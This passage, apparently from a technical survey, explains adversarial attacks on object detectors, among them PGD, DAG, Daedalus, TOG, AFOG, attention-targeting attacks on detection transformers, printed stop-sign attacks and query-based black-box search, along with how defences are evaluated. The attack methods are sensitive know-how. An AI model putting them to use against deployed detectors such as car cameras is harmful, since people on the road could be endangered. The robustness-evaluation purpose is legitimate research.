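### Brightness, contrast and movement

Noise budgets let every value change independently, but Cohen and colleagues also tested changes that apply to all values together. A brightness change adds one number to every value, $x = x_0 + \alpha_b$, and a contrast change multiplies every value by one factor. (They write the contrast change as $x = x_0 \times \alpha_c$ with $\alpha_c$ starting at 0, which would make the image black, so they presumably mean a factor of $1 + \alpha_c$.) With either change, the attacker chooses one number for a 256 × 256 colour image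 instead of 196,608.

Because the attacker has so little freedom, a larger range is manageable. For the runway detector, Cohen and colleagues allowed brightness changes of up to 0.02, or five grey levels, which is ten times their limit for noise. Their method certified far more images at a brightness change of 0.004 than at a noise level of 0.0008.

Every brightness change of up to 0.02 lies inside the L∞ ball of radius 0.02, so a proof of robustness for the ball would cover it. Everyday changes in light are much larger. If a cloud dims a scene by a tenth, a pixel at level 200 drops by 20 levels, while a budget of 8/255 allows only 8. A detector proven robust at 8/255 could still fail under that change.

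*IoUCert* lists two further families from earlier verification work: geometric changes, such as rotation, and convolutional ones, such as blurring. Geometric changes raise a problem specific to detection, because rotating or shifting the image also moves the object and its true box. Cohen and colleagues assume that their perturbations leave the true box in place, which is reasonable for noise and lighting but not for rotation or shifts.

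### Patches and printed signs

An L∞ limit of a few grey levels excludes anything conspicuous, such as a bright sticker on a car, a printed pattern on a T-shirt or a repainted road sign. Winter and colleagues leave patches out of their benchmark because a patch is measured by its size, shape and realism, which can't be fairly converted into grey levels. They also leave out physical attacks because nobody can standardise printing, lighting and camera angles in a digital test.

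The three-part threat model does not name a norm, and it excludes patches only if the norm is L∞. A patch of 20 × 20 pixels changes so few pixels that it would count as small in L0, and the earlier calculation shows that it can also fit an L2 budget of 35.

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, kept the white-box assumption and dropped the size limit. Their attacker has the weights and gradients of a Faster R-CNN detector but cannot touch the pixels that the camera delivers, only print a stop sign and put it up. In simplified form, they look for an altered sign $x'$ that solves

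$$\min_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{b,t}\big[L(M_t(b, x'), y')\big] + c\,\|x' - x_o\|_2^2$$

Here $x_o$ is the normal sign and $y'$ is the label the attacker wants, such as "person". $M_t$ randomly shifts, rotates and scales the sign and pastes it onto a background photograph $b$. The loss $L$ is low when the detector labels the sign $y'$. Averaging $L$ over many backgrounds and positions favours patterns that still work when the camera moves.

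The L2 distance appears here as a penalty with weight $c$, so it has no fixed limit. A smaller $c$ gives a more garish sign, but the attack works better at a distance and in bad light. Chen and colleagues found that a $c$ small enough to produce a robust attack made the sign hard for people to recognise, and they note that L2 is not a perfect measure of human perception. They therefore changed only the red area and not the white letters, so that a driver would see an oddly coloured stop sign.

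They printed the signs and photographed them indoors from 5 to 40 feet away, at angles of up to 60 degrees. With the stronger version of the "person" sign, the attack succeeded in 87% of the test positions. They counted a success only when "person" had the highest confidence of all the labels reported for the sign.

### Does the attacker need to hide?

The attacker in *ShapeShifter* has no reason to make the sign indistinguishable from a normal one. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that this is usually the case. They looked for a real product, service or system whose attackers would need to make changes nobody could detect, and found no compelling example. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the video or add borders to get past a copyright filter, because their viewers will tolerate the changes.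 Spammers compose their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

They also doubt that a norm measures how visible a perturbation is. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable, yet it changes pixel values by up to 255 levels along a sharp edge between black and white. The shift does little harm to a detector, because a box 100 pixels wide that stays put while the object moves by one pixel still has an IoU of 0.98.

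Gilmer and colleagues' most difficult argument for defenders to answer is the "test set attack", in which the attacker alters nothing and waits for an image that the model gets wrong. Detectors get many images wrong, and defences often make this attack easier by lowering accuracy on ordinary images. Winter and colleagues retrained a YOLOv3 detector on a mixture of EBAD and OSFD images. Its mAP under the OSFD attack rose from 6.6 to 67.2, but on unaltered images it fell from 75.8 to 71.9. If mAP could be averaged over images, which is only roughly true, retraining would raise the average when more than about 6% of images came from the OSFD attacker. Gilmer and colleagues cite a similar figure, 7.1%, for a defended image classifier. Few operators of street cameras would expect attacks that often, although a single missed pedestrian may matter far more than a few points of mAP.

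Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, partly disagrees in a separate passage. He argues that for security, the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them reliably, and gradient attacks let an attacker do both. He also defends research on small-norm perturbations as basic research that may become relevant to security later.

The norm ball was meant from the start to give evaluators any number of new test images without paying anyone to label them, since a small enough change leaves the correct label the same. The saving is greater for detection, because the boxes stay the same too. Goodfellow and two colleagues had introduced such examples as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems, but by 2018 they had not. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence for handwritten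 digits, which nobody had broken for L∞ changes of up to 0.3. They altered only the background, leaving the digit readable, and the defended model got every image wrong. It also misclassified digits with random lines drawn across them, after a median of six tries and with no access to the weights.

The remaining argument for the small ball is that it serves as a minimum test. Cohen and colleagues call stability under plausible perturbations "a minimal requirement" for having some confidence in a system, though they have noise and lighting in mind rather than an adversary. On this view, it does not matter whether a real attacker would stay within 8/255. If a change that no person can see makes a pedestrian disappear from the output, the detector has a fault, and the change is too small for anyone to argue that the altered image was an unfair test.

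The argument is sound when a detector fails, but passing is no evidence that a detector can handle stickers, clouds or a sign with a bag over it. A very small ε weakens even the minimum test. If ε is half an intensity level and the image is an unresized 8-bit file, no other 8-bit image lies within ε, so any detector that is right about the original file passes.

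## What does white-box access make possible?

Even a budget of 8/255 allows an enormous number of altered images, and nearly all of them are harmless. Random noise of that size barely affected the DETR detector. Knowing the architecture and weights makes it much easier for the attacker to find one of the rare harmful images. The attacker runs the network forwards to get the loss and then backwards, as in training, to get the slope of the loss for every value in the image at once. For a 640 × 640 image, this gives 1,228,800 slopes with about as much computation as a few ordinary runs.

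Knowing these slopes lets the attacker make many tiny effects add up. As a rough calculation, suppose that moving any one of the 1,228,800 input values from 0 to 1 would change the raw score behind a detection by only 0.0001. If the attacker moves every value by 8/255 in its harmful direction, the score changes by 1,228,800 × 0.0001 × 0.0314, or about 3.9, which is enough to lower a confidence of 0.88 to about 0.13. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel, and the typical change is about 0.0035.

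### Projected gradient descent

The simplest attack of this kind takes one step of size ε along the sign of each slope. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the slopes after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

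Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, α is the step size, and $S$ is the set of permitted changes. Π is the projection, which brings the image back within the budget. For an L∞ budget, it simply clips each value to within ε of the original. (The method climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative, hence "descent".)

Take a toy detector that sees two pixel values and returns a confidence $s$ that a car is present:

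$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = 40x_1 - 60x_2 + 5$$

The original image has pixel values (0.50, 0.40), which give z = 1 and a confidence of 0.73. The loss is −ln s, where s is the confidence, the budget is ε = 0.03 and the step size is α = 0.02. The gradient of the loss is (−10.8, 16.1). PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so it lowers the first pixel by 0.02 and raises the second by 0.02. At (0.48, 0.42), z is −1 and the confidence is 0.27, just above a threshold of 0.25.

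Another step would lead to (0.46, 0.44), but both pixels would then be 0.04 from where they started, which exceeds the limit of 0.03. The projection clips them to (0.47, 0.43). The confidence there is 0.12, and the detector no longer reports the car.

In this example, one step of 0.03 would have reached the same point, because z is a straight-line function of the pixels. In a real network the slopes change as the pixels change, so recomputing them at each step helps. Attackers also restart PGD from random points within the budget in case one run gets stuck.

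Mądry and colleagues tested how much PGD's starting point matters for small image classifiers. They ran it from 100,000 random starts around each of several images, and the runs ended at widely separated points with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but said that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls PGD the standard benchmark attack and credits Mądry and colleagues with arguing that it can find the worst-case perturbation, which is a stronger claim than they made.

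### From one label to thousands of boxes

The toy attack works because the confidence changes smoothly. If the program returned only "car" or "no car", the slope at a confidence of 0.73 would be zero and PGD would never move. A real detector's final output has the same problem, because the confidence threshold and NMS each either keep a box or delete it. Attackers therefore compute the loss on the raw candidate boxes, before either step. They need the final output only to check whether the attack has worked.

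Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, did this for two-stage detectors with a method called Dense Adversary Generation (DAG). It picks a random wrong label $l'_n$ for every proposed region $n$ and minimises

$$\sum_n \big[f_{l_n}(x) - f_{l'_n}(x)\big]$$

where $f_{l_n}$ is the network's raw score for the region's correct label. Each step counts only the regions that still have the correct label. The largest change in a step is half a grey level, and the attack stops after at most 150 steps. Nothing caps the total, although in the example that Xie and colleagues illustrate it stays under 10 levels.

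The proposed regions depend on the image, so after the attack the detector's first stage may propose new regions that the attack never considered, and the detector may label them correctly. An NMS step in the first stage normally reduces the proposals to about 300. Xie and colleagues raised its overlap limit from 0.70 to 0.90 while computing the attack, which left about 3,000. Almost any box the detector might propose later was then within a few pixels of one the attack had covered. An attacker with the weights can change this setting on a private copy of the detector.

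DAG cut the mAP of a Faster R-CNN detector from 72.07 to 3.36. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the same perturbation at random, the mAP was 71.97, so almost all of the damage came from the arrangement of the changes rather than their size.

Daedalus, the attack that fills the output with false detections, turned NMS from an obstacle into the target. Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, could not differentiate through NMS, but they could differentiate the sizes of the boxes that enter it. Their preferred loss is the average, over all candidates of the attacked classes, of

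$$(c_i - 1)^2 + \left(\frac{w_i h_i}{WH}\right)^2$$

where $c_i$ is a box's confidence, $w_i$ and $h_i$ are its width and height, and $W$ and $H$ are those of the image. Minimising the left-hand term gets boxes past the confidence threshold, and minimising the other shrinks them until they no longer overlap.

Wang and colleagues also tried minimising the overlaps directly. YOLOv3 produces 10,647 candidates, or nearly 57 million pairs, and this loss took 2,376 seconds per image, compared with 1,337 for the simpler one. When they required the loss to fall by 70%, the overlap loss succeeded on 20% of the images and the simpler loss on 70%, though they compared the two on only ten images.

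Daedalus reduced YOLOv3's mAP to at most 17.8, from a baseline of 45 to 59 depending on the NMS setting. The mAP reached zero once the required fall in the loss exceeded 20%. Requiring a larger fall mostly added distortion, which was on average 19 times larger at 70% than at 30%. Daedalus penalises distortion but does not cap it, so these results don't correspond to a fixed ε. A variant of NMS that lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them did not stop the attack either.

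### The loss selects the failure

DAG needs region proposals, so it can't directly attack a one-stage detector such as YOLO. Chow and colleagues removed this restriction in TOG by using the detector's training loss, which combines errors in objectness, box position and class. For YOLOv3, the objectness part compares each candidate's score with 1 if the candidate is responsible for an object, and with 0 otherwise.

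The attacker writes down a desired output $O^*$ and steps the image towards it:

$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi\big[x'_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x'_t, O^*))\big]$$

The minus sign makes the loss fall, so the image comes to look, to the network, like a training example with the answer $O^*$. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* gives these recipes:

| Intended failure | Loss | Reference output | Direction |
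|---|---|---|---|
| Objects vanish | objectness | no objects | down |
| False objects appear | objectness | no objects | up |
| Labels change | all parts | same boxes, new labels | down |
| Any error | all parts | correct output | up |

In the street photograph, the vanishing attack has to suppress three boxes around the car, with scores of 0.91, 0.84 and 0.47, which we treat here as objectness scores. When the desired answer is "no object", a box with score $C$ adds −ln(1 − C) to the loss, so these three add 2.41, 1.83 and 0.63. A background candidate with a score of 0.001 adds only 0.001. The attack therefore works mainly to lower the scores of all three boxes at once.

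The choice of loss can greatly change an attack's effect within the same perturbation budget. In the original TOG paper, the fabrication attack raised the whole training loss, measured against the detector's own clean output. It reduced the mAP of an SSD detector, another one-stage design, from 79.83 to 8.34. The later version in the table uses only the objectness loss, and it reduced the same type of detector from the same clean mAP to 0.50. Both used ε = 0.031, though other implementation details may have changed too.

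Making a detector output a specific wrong label is harder than making it output any wrong label. When the attack targeted the detector's least likely label for each object, it succeeded for under 80% of the objects, although nearly all were mislabelled. An attack can also use a localisation loss to move boxes away from objects. The RAP attack combines this loss with an objectness loss in the first stage of Faster R-CNN, and cut the mAP from 67.37 to 4.78.

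TOG needs only 10 steps of 0.008, and the version that aims for any error took between 0.39 and 1.68 seconds per image on the hardware of the time. It reduced the mAP of five detectors on PASCAL VOC to between 0.43 and 2.64. An attacker can make the attack faster by computing the perturbation in advance. Chow and colleagues spent 8 hours computing a single perturbation for many images, which can be added to a new image in about a thousandth of a second. It reduced one YOLOv3 model from 83.43 to 14.16 mAP but left an SSD model at 46.17. Under the threat model here, this is still a white-box attack because computing the perturbation required the victim's weights. Chow and colleagues call it a black-box attack because it needs no access to the model at run time.

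Phuc, Vuong and colleagues (2025) describe an attack that also raises the sum of the three losses in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*. It changes pixels only inside the predicted boxes and in proportion to the gradient, whose size PGD doesn't use. The smallest YOLOv8 model was the easiest to fool and the largest was the hardest. They report success rates above 80% at 10% distortion. They measure distortion as one minus the correlation between the original and altered images, which doesn't limit how much any single pixel can change and can't be converted into an ε.

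### Attacks on detection transformers

In DETR and its successors, a backbone network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors called tokens. An encoder then combines information across tokens, and a decoder uses the result to predict the objects. All of these steps are differentiable, so an attacker can still use PGD, even though there are no region proposals, dense objectness scores or NMS to attack.

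Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, adapted PGD to DETR using only the classification loss. They also designed an attack around DETR's decoder. It first takes a small step to disturb the class predictions, then minimises a weighted sum of a distance term and losses that reward wrong labels and misplaced boxes. The box losses come from the intermediate decoder layers as well as the last one, so the attack disturbs predictions while they are still forming. The distance term measures change from the image produced by the first step, so it leaves out the change made in that step.

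Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, present AFOG, which learns where to concentrate the perturbation. It builds the altered image as

$$x_{adv} = \Pi(x + A \odot P)$$

where $P$ is the perturbation, $A$ is a map with a weight for each pixel, and ⊙ multiplies them value by value. $P$ starts as random noise and $A$ as all ones. At each of 10 steps, the attack computes a box loss and a class loss against the clean predictions and updates both $P$ and $A$. Despite its name, this "attention map" belongs to the attack and is separate from the attention inside the detector.

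An L∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so the map can't shift budget from one pixel to another. It probably acts more like a per-pixel step size. In Yahn and colleagues' comparison with a version without the map, it improved the attack by 15.1% on average and 30.6% at most. In the failures they examined, the map was concentrated on the wrong part of the image. In one, it missed a fire hydrant entirely, and the detector still found the hydrant.

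Plain AFOG lowered the mAP of all 12 transformers tested, but by uneven amounts. DETA still scored 25.6, down from 62.9, and AlignDETR 18.1, down from 51.4. A variant, AFOG-V, uses "no objects" as the desired output, like TOG's vanishing attack. It reduced DETA to 3.7 and AlignDETR to 1.6. Their apparent resistance therefore came from the choice of loss, and testing with plain AFOG alone would have overstated their robustness.

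The attack time depends mainly on the size of the model. Attacking an image took about 1.5 seconds for DETR-R50, which has 40 million parameters, and 54 seconds for EVA, which has over a billion. AFOG also works on convolutional detectors, where it does slightly better than TOG on SSD and Faster R-CNN and slightly worse on YOLOv3.

### Attacking the encoder's attention

AFOG's loss still depends on boxes and labels. The August 2026 attack by Jayasundara and colleagues instead targets the encoder's attention, the mechanism by which tokens gather information, and uses no boxes or labels while it changes the image.

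For each token $t$, the encoder computes a raw score, or logit, $z_s$ for every token $s$ that it might draw on. A function called softmax turns these logits into positive weights $a_s$ that add up to 1. The token then receives a weighted average of the other tokens' content:

$$a_s = \frac{e^{z_s}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}, \qquad o_t = \sum_s a_s v_s$$

A token on a car's door might attend mostly to other parts of the car, and the attack tries to disrupt this pattern. It runs the detector once on the clean image and selects the tokens inside boxes with a confidence above 0.5. For each selected token, it converts the clean row of logits into a corrupted target row. PGD then changes the image to minimise the squared difference between the actual logits and the target, averaged over the selected tokens and the encoder's attention heads.

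Jayasundara and colleagues define four targets. Consider a row with only four logits, (3, 2, 1, 0), which gives weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03:

| Target | Corrupted logits | Resulting weights | DETR-R50 mAP | DINO-Swin-L mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion: make all equal | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.97 | 4.73 |
| Re-ranking: reverse the order | (0, 1, 2, 3) | 0.03, 0.09, 0.24, 0.64 | 1.28 | 1.44 |
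| Permutation: shuffle at random | (1, 3, 0, 2) | 0.09, 0.64, 0.03, 0.24 | 2.58 | 9.22 |
| Peak-suppression: move the peak to the least-used token and flatten the rest | (0, 0, 0, 3) | 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.87 | 2.48 | 1.59 |

The mAP figures are for COCO, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 10 steps of 2/255. Without an attack, DETR-R50 scores 42.1 and DINO-Swin-L scores 56.8. DINO is a later detection transformer in which each token attends to a few learned locations instead of the whole image. The attack corrupts the weights for those locations in the same way.

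White-box access lets an attacker compute the attack's loss and its gradient with respect to the pixels. The loss is a function of the logits, which a detector never returns to its users, and backpropagating from the logits through the encoder and backbone to the pixels requires the network's internal activations. An attacker who sees only the final boxes can't calculate this loss. They could compute the attack on a substitute model, but that would be a transfer attack.

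The attack's strength depends on which values inside the model it targets, and in which encoder layer. When Jayasundara and colleagues ran dispersion on the weights after softmax, DETR-R50 kept 7.96 mAP, making it a weaker attack than AFOG, which left 4.1. Softmax flattens out when one weight is close to 1, so little gradient gets through. Targeting only the last of the six encoder layers left 0.97 mAP, while targeting any other single layer left between 2.57 and 7.36. Targeting all six together left 1.03, so adding the other five layers didn't help.

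They report that their attack, with a quarter of the budget or half the steps, still beat AFOG at full strength on DETR-R50. Their comparison for DINO-Swin-L, 1.44 mAP against 7.3 for the strongest earlier attack, is less secure because it uses plain AFOG. The results that Yahn and colleagues published for AFOG-V change the picture:

| Detector | Clean | AFOG | AFOG-V | Attention attack, dispersion |
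|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.97 |
| DETR-R101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 0.93 |
| DINO-R50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 4.18 |
| DINO-ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.98 |
| DINO-Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 4.73 |
| DINO-InternImage | 56.9 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.75 |
| DINO-FocalNet | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 4.12 |
| DINO-EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 11.56 |

AFOG-V beats dispersion on all six DINO models. Re-ranking beats AFOG-V on DINO-Swin-L, at 1.44 against 2.4, a much smaller lead than 1.44 against 7.3. The attention attack's clear advantage is on the two original DETR models.

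Jayasundara and colleagues conclude from the success of all four targets that the weakness lies in the attention itself, but their experiment doesn't quite isolate the attention. A change to the image can affect the logits in the first encoder layer only through the backbone's output tokens, which also supply the content $v_s$ that the attention averages. The decoder may therefore fail because of bad content, bad attention weights or both. Running the attacked image with the attention weights from the clean image, and checking whether the detector finds the objects again, would help to separate the two causes.

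### What a defender cannot keep secret

Under this threat model, a defence has to work even when the attacker knows how it works, including any preprocessing such as a resizing step or a noise filter. Elboher and colleagues mention only the architecture and weights, which a defender might argue don't include these steps. But if defenders could keep them secret, anyone could make a detector look robust by putting an undisclosed step in front of it.

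Results on image resolution show that such a secret can be misleading. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* reports that TOG images computed for a YOLOv3 detector with 416 × 416 inputs reduced its mAP to 0.56 at that size. When the detector ran at other sizes between 352 and 480 pixels, its mAP on the same images was between 11.02 and 25.26. Changing the input size weakened DAG much more. Images computed for a Faster R-CNN with 600 × 600 inputs reduced its mAP to 2.84 at that size, but only to 62.89 at 300 × 300, where its mAP on clean images is 65.33.

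A defender who ran only that last test could report that shrinking the image restores 96% of the accuracy. But the attack fails there because its perturbation was built for a different image size. Small inputs alone don't protect a detector, since TOG reduced an SSD detector built for 300 × 300 images to 0.86 mAP. Resizing usually computes weighted averages of pixels, so an attacker who knows the method can pass gradients through it like any other layer.

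With white-box access, an attacker can also attack through a filter $g$ placed in front of a detector $f$, by taking the gradient of the loss on $f(g(x+\delta))$ instead of $f(x+\delta)$. If the defence also includes an alarm for suspicious images, the attacker can add the alarm's score to the loss and try to lower that score too. Nguyen and colleagues describe a "gray-box" setting in which the attacker knows the architecture of a defence network but not its parameters. A defence that works in that setting may still fail against an attacker who knows the parameters.

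Even with white-box access, an attacker can't look up in advance the random choices a defence makes afresh for each image. But an attacker who knows the range of possible choices can average the loss over many of them, as Chen and colleagues did with the positions and backgrounds of their printed stop sign. Some defences also include steps that give PGD misleading gradients, which may be the only reason an attack fails.

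Keeping the weights secret is often impractical. Wang and colleagues surveyed 1,696 object-detection projects on GitHub in 2019 and found that 1,561 used one of seven popular models. Many of them loaded the same publicly available trained weights.

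## What do unlimited queries add?

An attacker who holds a detector's weights can already run it on as many images as their computer has time for, but white-box access doesn't specify how long they search. TOG stops after 10 steps and DAG after at most 150, so their results show what an attacker can find within those limits. Elboher and colleagues give their attacker unlimited queries, which removes any cap on steps, restarts from new random points and time per image.

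The assumption also rules out some defences that a company offering object detection over the internet could use, such as charging for queries, capping them or looking for suspicious patterns in them. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025), a study of black-box attacks under realistic conditions, cites two defences that look for patterns. "Stateful detection" records past queries and looks for long runs of near-identical images, while PIHA compares images by a short fingerprint called a perceptual hash. Neither can stop an attacker who does all the experimenting on a private copy of the detector and submits only the finished image.

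### The price of a gradient

An attacker without the weights can still estimate the slope of the loss for one value in the image. They raise that value by a small amount $h$, run the detector again and see how much the loss changes:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x)}{h}$$

Here $e_i$ is an image that is 1 at the $i$-th value and 0 elsewhere. Finding the slopes this way for a 640 × 640 colour image takes one query for each of its 1,228,800 values, plus one for the original image. An attacker with the weights gets all the slopes from one forward and one backward pass, which together take about as long as three ordinary runs. If a run takes 10 milliseconds, finding the slopes takes 0.03 seconds with the weights and 3.4 hours with queries alone. Ten steps of PGD take 0.3 seconds with the weights and 34 hours with queries alone.

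Queries to someone else's detector may also cost money. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* gives a price of $0.001 per query for commercial image classifiers in 2017. At that price, a single gradient would cost about $1,229. Because of this price and slow network connections, its tests of those services covered only changes with few possible settings.

Rounding can defeat the method. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that moving one value across its whole range changes a detection's raw score by 0.0001. Changing it by one grey level then shifts the score by about 0.0000004, so a service that rounds confidence scores to three decimals will almost always return the same number.

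### Random directions

Black-box attacks get around this by changing many values at once. Natural evolution strategies (NES) adds random noise $\epsilon_j$ to the whole image $M$ times, measures how much each version helps the attack, and averages the noise patterns with those rewards $r_j$ as weights:

$$g \approx \frac{1}{M\sigma}\sum_{j=1}^{M} r_j\,\epsilon_j$$

where σ is the size of the noise. The result points roughly along the gradient, but only very roughly when $M$ is much smaller than the number of values. With 4,000 noise patterns and 1,228,800 equally steep slopes, the estimate has the right sign for only about 52% of the values. In the earlier example, an attacker who followed the exact signs lowered a confidence of 0.88 to 0.13. Following these estimated signs would lower it to about 0.86.

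Experiments on real detectors gave a similarly weak result. In *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022) present what they believe is the first query-based black-box attack designed for object detectors. Their attacker sees only the boxes left after NMS and each box's top-label score. They compared several methods on 100 COCO images, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13 grey levels) and roughly 4,000 queries per image. NES reduced the mAP of a Faster R-CNN detector only from 0.51 to 0.49.

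### Local search

Square Attack uses random search instead of estimating gradients. It changes a randomly placed square of the image, keeps the change only if the attack's loss improves, and uses smaller squares as the search goes on. Liang and colleagues' own method, PRFA, builds on this by searching mainly around the detected objects, giving the two halves of each square opposite signs, and trying up to four places per query.

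| Detector | Clean mAP | NES | Square Attack | PRFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| ATSS | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| FCOS | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

Most of the improvement over NES comes from local search itself. PRFA's additions help clearly on Faster R-CNN but hardly at all on YOLOv3, and plain Square Attack does slightly better than PRFA on FCOS.

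PRFA used an average of 3,331 queries per image on Faster R-CNN, close to the cap of 4,000, so it must have reached or nearly reached the cap on many images. The remaining mAP of 0.21 therefore probably reflects the cap as much as the detector. In the same paper, three attacks that used the detector's gradients reduced its mAP to between 0.01 and 0.05. Nguyen and colleagues list differing query limits among the reasons published attack results are hard to compare.

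Newer detectors show a similar pattern. In *Out-of-the-box*, Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) ran Square Attack on YOLOv11 for up to 3,500 iterations per image, using COCO images in which the detector found exactly one object. The perturbation was limited in L2 to an average change of about 4 grey levels. The attack removed the detection in 27.7% of images, changed its label in 5.4% and added a false detection in 79.2%. Adding a box is probably easiest because only one of thousands of candidates has to rise above the confidence threshold, whereas hiding an object requires suppressing every good box on it.

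Successful removals took 274 queries on average. This average can't include failures, because the 72% of images that failed took 3,500 iterations each and would push it above 2,500. Most successes therefore came early, and a somewhat higher cap would probably have added few more. This is a limitation of random search, and a gradient attack might well have succeeded on many of the remaining images.

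Navaratnarajah and colleagues also restricted the search to a small set of pixels that alone is enough to produce the detection. Square Attack then usually needed fewer queries, but finding those pixels takes about 2,125 runs of the model per image. They argue that one search for the pixels can serve several attacks. Even so, by their averages, the restriction saves Square Attack at most about 1,090 queries over all three goals combined, roughly half of what finding the pixels takes. The real benefit is that the attack is less visible, because it changes around 5% of the image's values instead of nearly all of them.

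### Fewer values to search

Random directions work much better when the attacker has fewer values to adjust. A patch of 40 × 40 pixels has only 4,800 values, and the attacker can change each one across its full range. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) use this in an attack called PatchBandit, which chooses a position for a square patch, improves the pattern with NES, and enlarges the patch when progress stalls. They count an attack as successful if the confidence of the image's top class falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or lower.

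PatchBandit succeeded on 77.5% of images against YOLOv5, 89.7% against Faster R-CNN and 59.1% against YOLOS, a transformer. The median patch covered 8.3% of the image for YOLOv5 and YOLOS and 0.9% for Faster R-CNN. These patches are plainly visible, so the success rates are weak evidence of what an attacker limited to small perturbations could achieve.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues report two sets of query counts for their attack. The median is 1,079 for YOLOv5 and 177 for Faster R-CNN in one table, but 49 and 8 in another. The larger numbers are exactly 22 times the smaller ones plus one, and the same holds for the attack's fixed-size version with a 160-pixel patch. The smaller numbers are therefore almost certainly iterations of 22 queries each, with one extra query at the start. The paper uses 49 to claim over a thousand times fewer queries than an earlier attack that needed 110,000, but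 with 1,079 queries the reduction is about a hundredfold. For YOLOS, both tables give 290, which could be queries or iterations.

### Averaging over randomness

A defender can make a detector unpredictable, for instance by adding fresh random noise to every image or resizing it by a random amount. As with the printed stop sign, the attacker can respond by averaging the loss over many possible random choices $r$:

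$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x+\delta), y)\big] \approx \max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L(f_{r_k}(x+\delta), y)$$

The error in this average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so 100 times as many runs make it ten times as precise. A query limit caps $K$, and without one the attacker can make the average as precise as they like. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) recount how attacks defeated an early defence based on random transformations by using the same transformations. They accept that randomness helps against black-box attackers who depend on queries.

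Randomness in a model can even help an attacker who can submit the same image to the deployed system repeatedly. If the model is right with probability $p$ on each try, it is right on all $N$ tries with probability $p^N$, which is about 0.37 for $p = 0.99$ and $N = 100$. Lucas and colleagues tested this on randomised smoothing, a defence in which an image classifier takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the image. Against an attacker who kept trying, the randomised version was less robust than a version that reused the same noise every time.

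This argument requires repeated access to the deployed system, because an attacker who runs a private copy many times learns how often an image succeeds but not whether it will succeed next time. The argument also assumes that one success is enough, which may not be true against a car that combines detections from many video frames.

Lucas and colleagues go further and argue that randomness contributes little to the strength of such defences. One of their examples is DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images. Under a PGD attack, classifiers with this defence kept 88% accuracy with fresh noise, 67% with a single fixed noise pattern and 83% with two alternating patterns. Most of the protection does seem to come from the noise removal, but the 21-point drop with a single pattern suggests that randomness also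 matters.

### Unlimited queries and unlimited computation

An attacker whom nobody stops from querying the model still needs a computer to run it. Trying every permitted image is out of the question even for tiny pictures. The traffic-sign images that Elboher and colleagues used are 64 × 64 pixels, or 12,288 colour values. Suppose the attacker may lower each value by one grey level, leave it alone or raise it by one. Ignoring values already at 0 or 255, the number of possible images is

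$$3^{12{,}288} \approx 10^{5863}$$

A billion computers that had each tested a billion images per second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10³⁵ images, which is too few to try every combination for 25 of the 4,096 pixels.

If "unlimited" is taken literally, however, the attacker can finish this search. There are finitely many image files of a given size, so an attacker who tries them all will find a successful one if there is one. This requires the final boxes but not the weights, so white-box access affects only how long the search takes. Speed matters a great deal to real attackers and to anyone running an attack test, because they have to find the image in a reasonable time.

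### From attacks found to attacks that exist

Without a limit on the search, the outcome no longer depends on the attacker's method. The question changes from "did this attack succeed?" to "does any successful input exist?". Elboher and colleagues' definition of robustness already has this form, since it requires that no image within the budget meet the attacker's goal, and it does not mention gradients, steps or queries. The maximum in the attack formula of Winter and colleagues likewise covers every permitted change, although an actual attack examines only a tiny part of them:

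$$L(x + \delta_{\text{found}}, \theta, y) \le \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(x + \delta, \theta, y)$$

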